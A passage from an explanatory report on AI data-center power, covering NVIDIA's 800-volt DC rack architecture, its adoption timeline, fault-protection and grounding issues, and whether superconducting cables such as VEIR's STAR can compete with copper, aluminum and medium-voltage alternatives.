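NVIDIA developed the design with Google and Microsoft, and says more than 80 companies are building equipment for it. Converge Digest lists Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Lambda among the operators testing it, and reports that Foxconn plans to use it at its Kaohsiung-1 AI center in Taiwan. In March 2026, Flex (2026) announced a power rack for Vera Rubin, and Delta showed one rated at 660 kilowatts.

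Huntington and Tu reported that the power rack was scheduled for production in the third quarter of 2026 and the power center for deployment a year later at the earliest. Tu (2026) reports in *Delta's move into HVDC signals a shift in AI data-center power* that Delta's chairman, Ping Cheng, said in August that the company's high-voltage DC equipment had reached the shipment stage. But according to 今周刊's *AI吃電怪獸 800伏特電源革命開跑！光寶科、台達電…雙雄領軍34家台廠搶攻新賽局*, an October report from Taiwan, Delta expected to ship only small quantities by the end of the year. Its competitor Lite-On was still validating its power rack and planned mass production for the third quarter of 2027.

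Delta was to ship slightly more products for ±400 volts than for 800 volts in 2026. A ±400-volt system has one conductor 400 volts above earth and the other 400 volts below, so they are still 800 volts apart and the current is the same. Analysts expected the two products to provide about 1 percent of Delta's 2026 revenue in total, according to 聯合新聞網's *台達電第3季 EPS 為9.04元 法人看好全年上看38元*.

The research firm TrendForce forecast in June that 800-volt power would be widely used in about 2028, according to 魏 in *輝達800V電源架構Q3起備貨 Rubin Ultra世代擴大採用*. It noted that NVIDIA's power rack is optional and that a Vera Rubin rack can still run on built-in power supplies. In 2025, NVIDIA had planned to begin full-scale production in 2027 with the Kyber rack. SemiAnalysis, which reported Kyber's delay, expects large-scale use of racks that run directly on 800 volts to slip beyond 2028, according to Chen (2026)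 in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*.

Vera Rubin racks also run on AC, so strong sales don't show that operators have switched to DC. Observer reports that the first production shipments brought NVIDIA nearly $20 billion in one quarter, when Delta's 800-volt sales were still tiny. Paulo Ruiz, chief executive of the equipment maker Eaton, called the move to DC "real" in November but said its timing "is not under our control", according to *Eaton CEO* (Martucci, 2026).

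If VEIR sells STAR mainly as an 800 V DC cable, few data centers will have equipment to connect it to before 2028. VEIR could offer an AC version sooner, but alternating current would heat the superconductor.

### What still holds 800 V DC back?

The main technical problem is stopping a fault, because arcs last longer in direct current. Huntington and Tu expect the first systems to use conventional molded-case breakers, which can take up to about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault. During that time, the racks need a second supply or enough stored energy to keep running. Solid-state breakers react in less than a millisecond, but they still need certification, a reliable supply chain and competitive prices.

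The industry also hasn't chosen how to connect an 800-volt system to earth. Huntington and Tu compare four methods. A solid connection makes a fault easy to detect but lets a large current flow. A system with no connection can keep running after a first fault, but the fault is hard to find. The other two methods use a resistor to limit the current while leaving enough to detect. The choice affects the breakers, the sensors and the danger to anyone who touches a live part.

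The rack connector protects technicians with a mechanical lock and a switch that cuts the power before anyone can unplug it. An operator who stays with AC avoids most of these questions and the unfinished certification of DC equipment, because inspectors and electricians have worked with AC for decades.

### Other ways to use ordinary metal

**Bringing medium voltage closer to the racks** removes most of the long low-voltage feeder. At 34,500 volts AC, 4.8 megawatts takes about 80 amperes per phase, compared with 6,000 amperes at 800 V DC. But the operator needs trained staff and enough room near the racks for transformers and switchgear. Placing this equipment just outside the wall, as in NVIDIA's power-block design, often solves the space problem.

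**Power equipment beside the load** keeps the DC run to a few metres. With one power rack for every two compute racks, a row with 16 compute racks needs 8 power racks, so a third of the positions hold no AI chips. Each power rack also needs 12 to 24 AC cables of 100 amperes. The building's AC feeders must still carry all the row's power, so this option helps with the rack's wiring but not with an overloaded feeder.

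**Larger or liquid-cooled busbars** let an operator keep 54 volts inside the rack for longer. NVIDIA plans fully liquid-cooled power shelves for up to 570 kilowatts, which is more than 10,500 amperes at 54 volts. Liquid removes the heat but doesn't prevent the loss. If cooling allows three times the earlier loading of 2.1 amperes per square millimetre, the busbar needs a third of the copper but loses three times as much voltage per metre. At 800 volts, it would reach a 1 percent loss after about 37 metres instead of 110, so liquid cooling suits racks and short rows better than long feeders.

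**Aluminum** is lighter and cheaper than copper. Its resistivity is about 1.64 times copper's, but its density is only 0.3 times as high, so an aluminum conductor with the same resistance weighs about half as much. Delivering 1 megawatt over 500 metres at 800 volts would take 12 tonnes of aluminum instead of 24 tonnes of copper. However, the conductor's cross-section would be 64 percent larger, which would make a shortage of space worse. Electricians also have to prepare the joints carefully because aluminum forms an insulating oxide.

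**A higher DC voltage** is also possible. Lee and colleagues list ±750 volts among the options for data centers. That puts 1,500 volts between the conductors, the upper limit for low-voltage DC under international standards. Carrying 1 megawatt over 200 metres would need about 1.1 tonnes of copper at 1,500 volts, compared with 3.9 tonnes at 800. But NVIDIA and its partners are designing their equipment for 800 volts, so an operator who chose 1,500 would need another voltage conversion before the racks.

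### How 800 V DC could help superconductors

The move to 800 V DC makes copper feeders smaller, which weakens the case for replacing them. But it also removes several obstacles for VEIR, because direct current suits superconductors and VEIR designed STAR for up to 800 volts. At 800 volts, STAR would carry 3,750 amperes, enough to feed three of NVIDIA's 1,250-ampere row busways.

Equipment around the cable would help too. NVIDIA wants small energy stores in or near the racks to smooth the swings in the chips' power use. That would lower the peak current, so a superconducting feeder would need fewer tapes. Huntington and Tu also want every DC source to limit the current it can supply during a fault. If a source in the 3-megawatt example limited its current to 1.2 times normal, a short circuit would draw 4,500 amperes from it, less than the cable's critical current of 4,800 amperes at 77 K.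 Any capacitors connected to the cable could still briefly push the current higher.

VEIR would still need its own protection. The largest solid-state breaker NVIDIA is developing carries 1,250 amperes, a third of STAR's 3,750. A conventional breaker for that current might be too slow unless the cable has extra copper.

### Rack, data hall or campus?

Superconductors make no sense **inside the rack**. A future 1-megawatt rack will draw 1,250 amperes at 800 volts. A 2-metre copper bar would lose about 200 watts, while cooling a superconducting bar's four current leads would take about 3,200 watts. The leads and cryostat would also take up space the operator wants for computers.

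**In the data hall**, ordinary metal is usually the better choice too. Suppose a copper busduct carries 6,000 amperes over the 50 metres between a power block and the racks it supplies. At the loading and price assumed earlier, the copper weighs about 2.6 tonnes and costs about $31,000. It loses 24 kilowatts, or 0.5 percent of the power. A superconducting cable's refrigerator would use about 16 kilowatts at full load, but the 8 kilowatts saved can't justify spending about $110,000 on the tape alone.

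A low-voltage cable like STAR has its strongest case when the power block has to be several hundred metres away, or when the current has to pass through a shaft or ceiling that is already full.

**Across the campus**, the operator can choose among many voltages. The 300-megawatt link at 33,000 volts described earlier carries enough current to make a superconducting cable attractive in a narrow trench. At 132,000 volts, the current falls to about 1,300 amperes, which ordinary cables can carry, but the operator needs another substation. Superconductors are therefore a good option where there is no land for that substation or no room for a wide trench. VEIR hasn't demonstrated a cable for this job.

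### Retrofits or new campuses?

Suppliers tend to design for large new sites. Aether's main example is a 75-megawatt block, and VEIR is preparing reference designs for AI data centers. New sites suit suppliers because contractors can install and test the cooling plant before any servers arrive, and one customer may order many identical cables. A design that changes where the power rooms go also has to be in the plans early.

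The designer of an empty site has the most freedom to avoid long low-voltage cable routes. NVIDIA's building block for a new campus is a 20-megawatt unit. Feeding it at 34,500 volts takes about 335 amperes in each phase, an ordinary current for a copper cable. The unit's power blocks can stand right outside the hall, and the designer can reserve enough space for the trenches.

An existing building offers fewer choices because its walls, shafts and substation are already in place. Closing a hall to widen a cable route may cost far more than the cable. In the British substation study, too, the superconducting option's main advantage was fitting where the conventional one couldn't. Existing sites are also valuable where new ones can't get power. Song and colleagues report that grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada had paused new connection requests.

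For these reasons, constrained retrofit routes are the most likely first market, though it may be small. The site needs spare grid capacity to supply the extra cable and room for a refrigerator or a nitrogen tank. NVIDIA aims its power rack at the same buildings and promises that operators can install it without changing the building's electrical system. A superconducting feeder helps only if the existing feeders can't bring enough power to the row.

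Suppliers' hopes for new campuses depend heavily on cheaper superconducting tape. If the price fell from $150 to $50 per kA-m, the minimum length at which tape for a 3-megawatt DC link costs no more than copper would drop from 415 metres to about 140, not counting the rest of the system. Many more routes on a large site would meet that minimum.

### Which other companies offer superconducting cables?

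VEIR's competitors range from established cable makers to companies that mainly sell tape.

| Company | Relevant product | Voltage | Most advanced public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEIR, United States | STAR data center cable | Up to 800 V | 3 MW demonstration in a simulated data center |
| Vision Electric, Germany | Busbars for industry and data centers | 800 V DC for data centers | 200,000 A smelter busbar in progress |
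| Aether, a prospective supplier | Data center feeders | 800 V DC | Design |
| Tokamak Energy, Britain | Superconducting busways | No standard product yet | Study of data center use |
| Nexans, France | Grid, rail and data center cables | 1.5 kV DC to medium-voltage AC | Cables in service |
| LS Cable, South Korea | Grid cables | 23 kV AC at Shingal | Cable in service since 2019 |
| SuperNode, Ireland | DC cables for grids and offshore wind | Above data center distribution levels | Development |
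| Subra, Denmark | Tape and cable | Depends on the buyer's design | Series production of tape |
| MetOx, United States | Tape | Depends on the buyer's design | Tape production, with expansion planned |

Nexans is probably the strongest competitor for a low-voltage DC link. It made the two Montparnasse cables, which supply a real, fluctuating load, while VEIR has reported only a demonstration. Each cable can deliver 5.25 megawatts, compared with STAR's 3. But VEIR has built its product and business around data centers, so it may adapt faster to what their operators want.

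Vision Electric is VEIR's most direct competitor inside the building. Its 800-volt busbar addresses the same problem as STAR, and the Hamburg smelter will give it experience with a far larger current. A smelter can accommodate wide busbars and heavy equipment, though, so success there wouldn't show that the product fits into a crowded data hall.

LS Cable and SuperNode are better suited to links between substations and buildings, where the voltage is higher. MetOx and Subra make the tape that every cable design needs, so they could gain whichever design succeeds. MetOx could supply VEIR, while Subra also makes cable and could compete with VEIR.

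As of early December 2026, none of these companies appears to have announced a superconducting cable supplying AI racks in a working data center. VEIR is therefore not clearly behind its superconducting rivals in this market, but a cautious operator can instead buy copper, aluminum or medium-voltage equipment, which has been used for decades.
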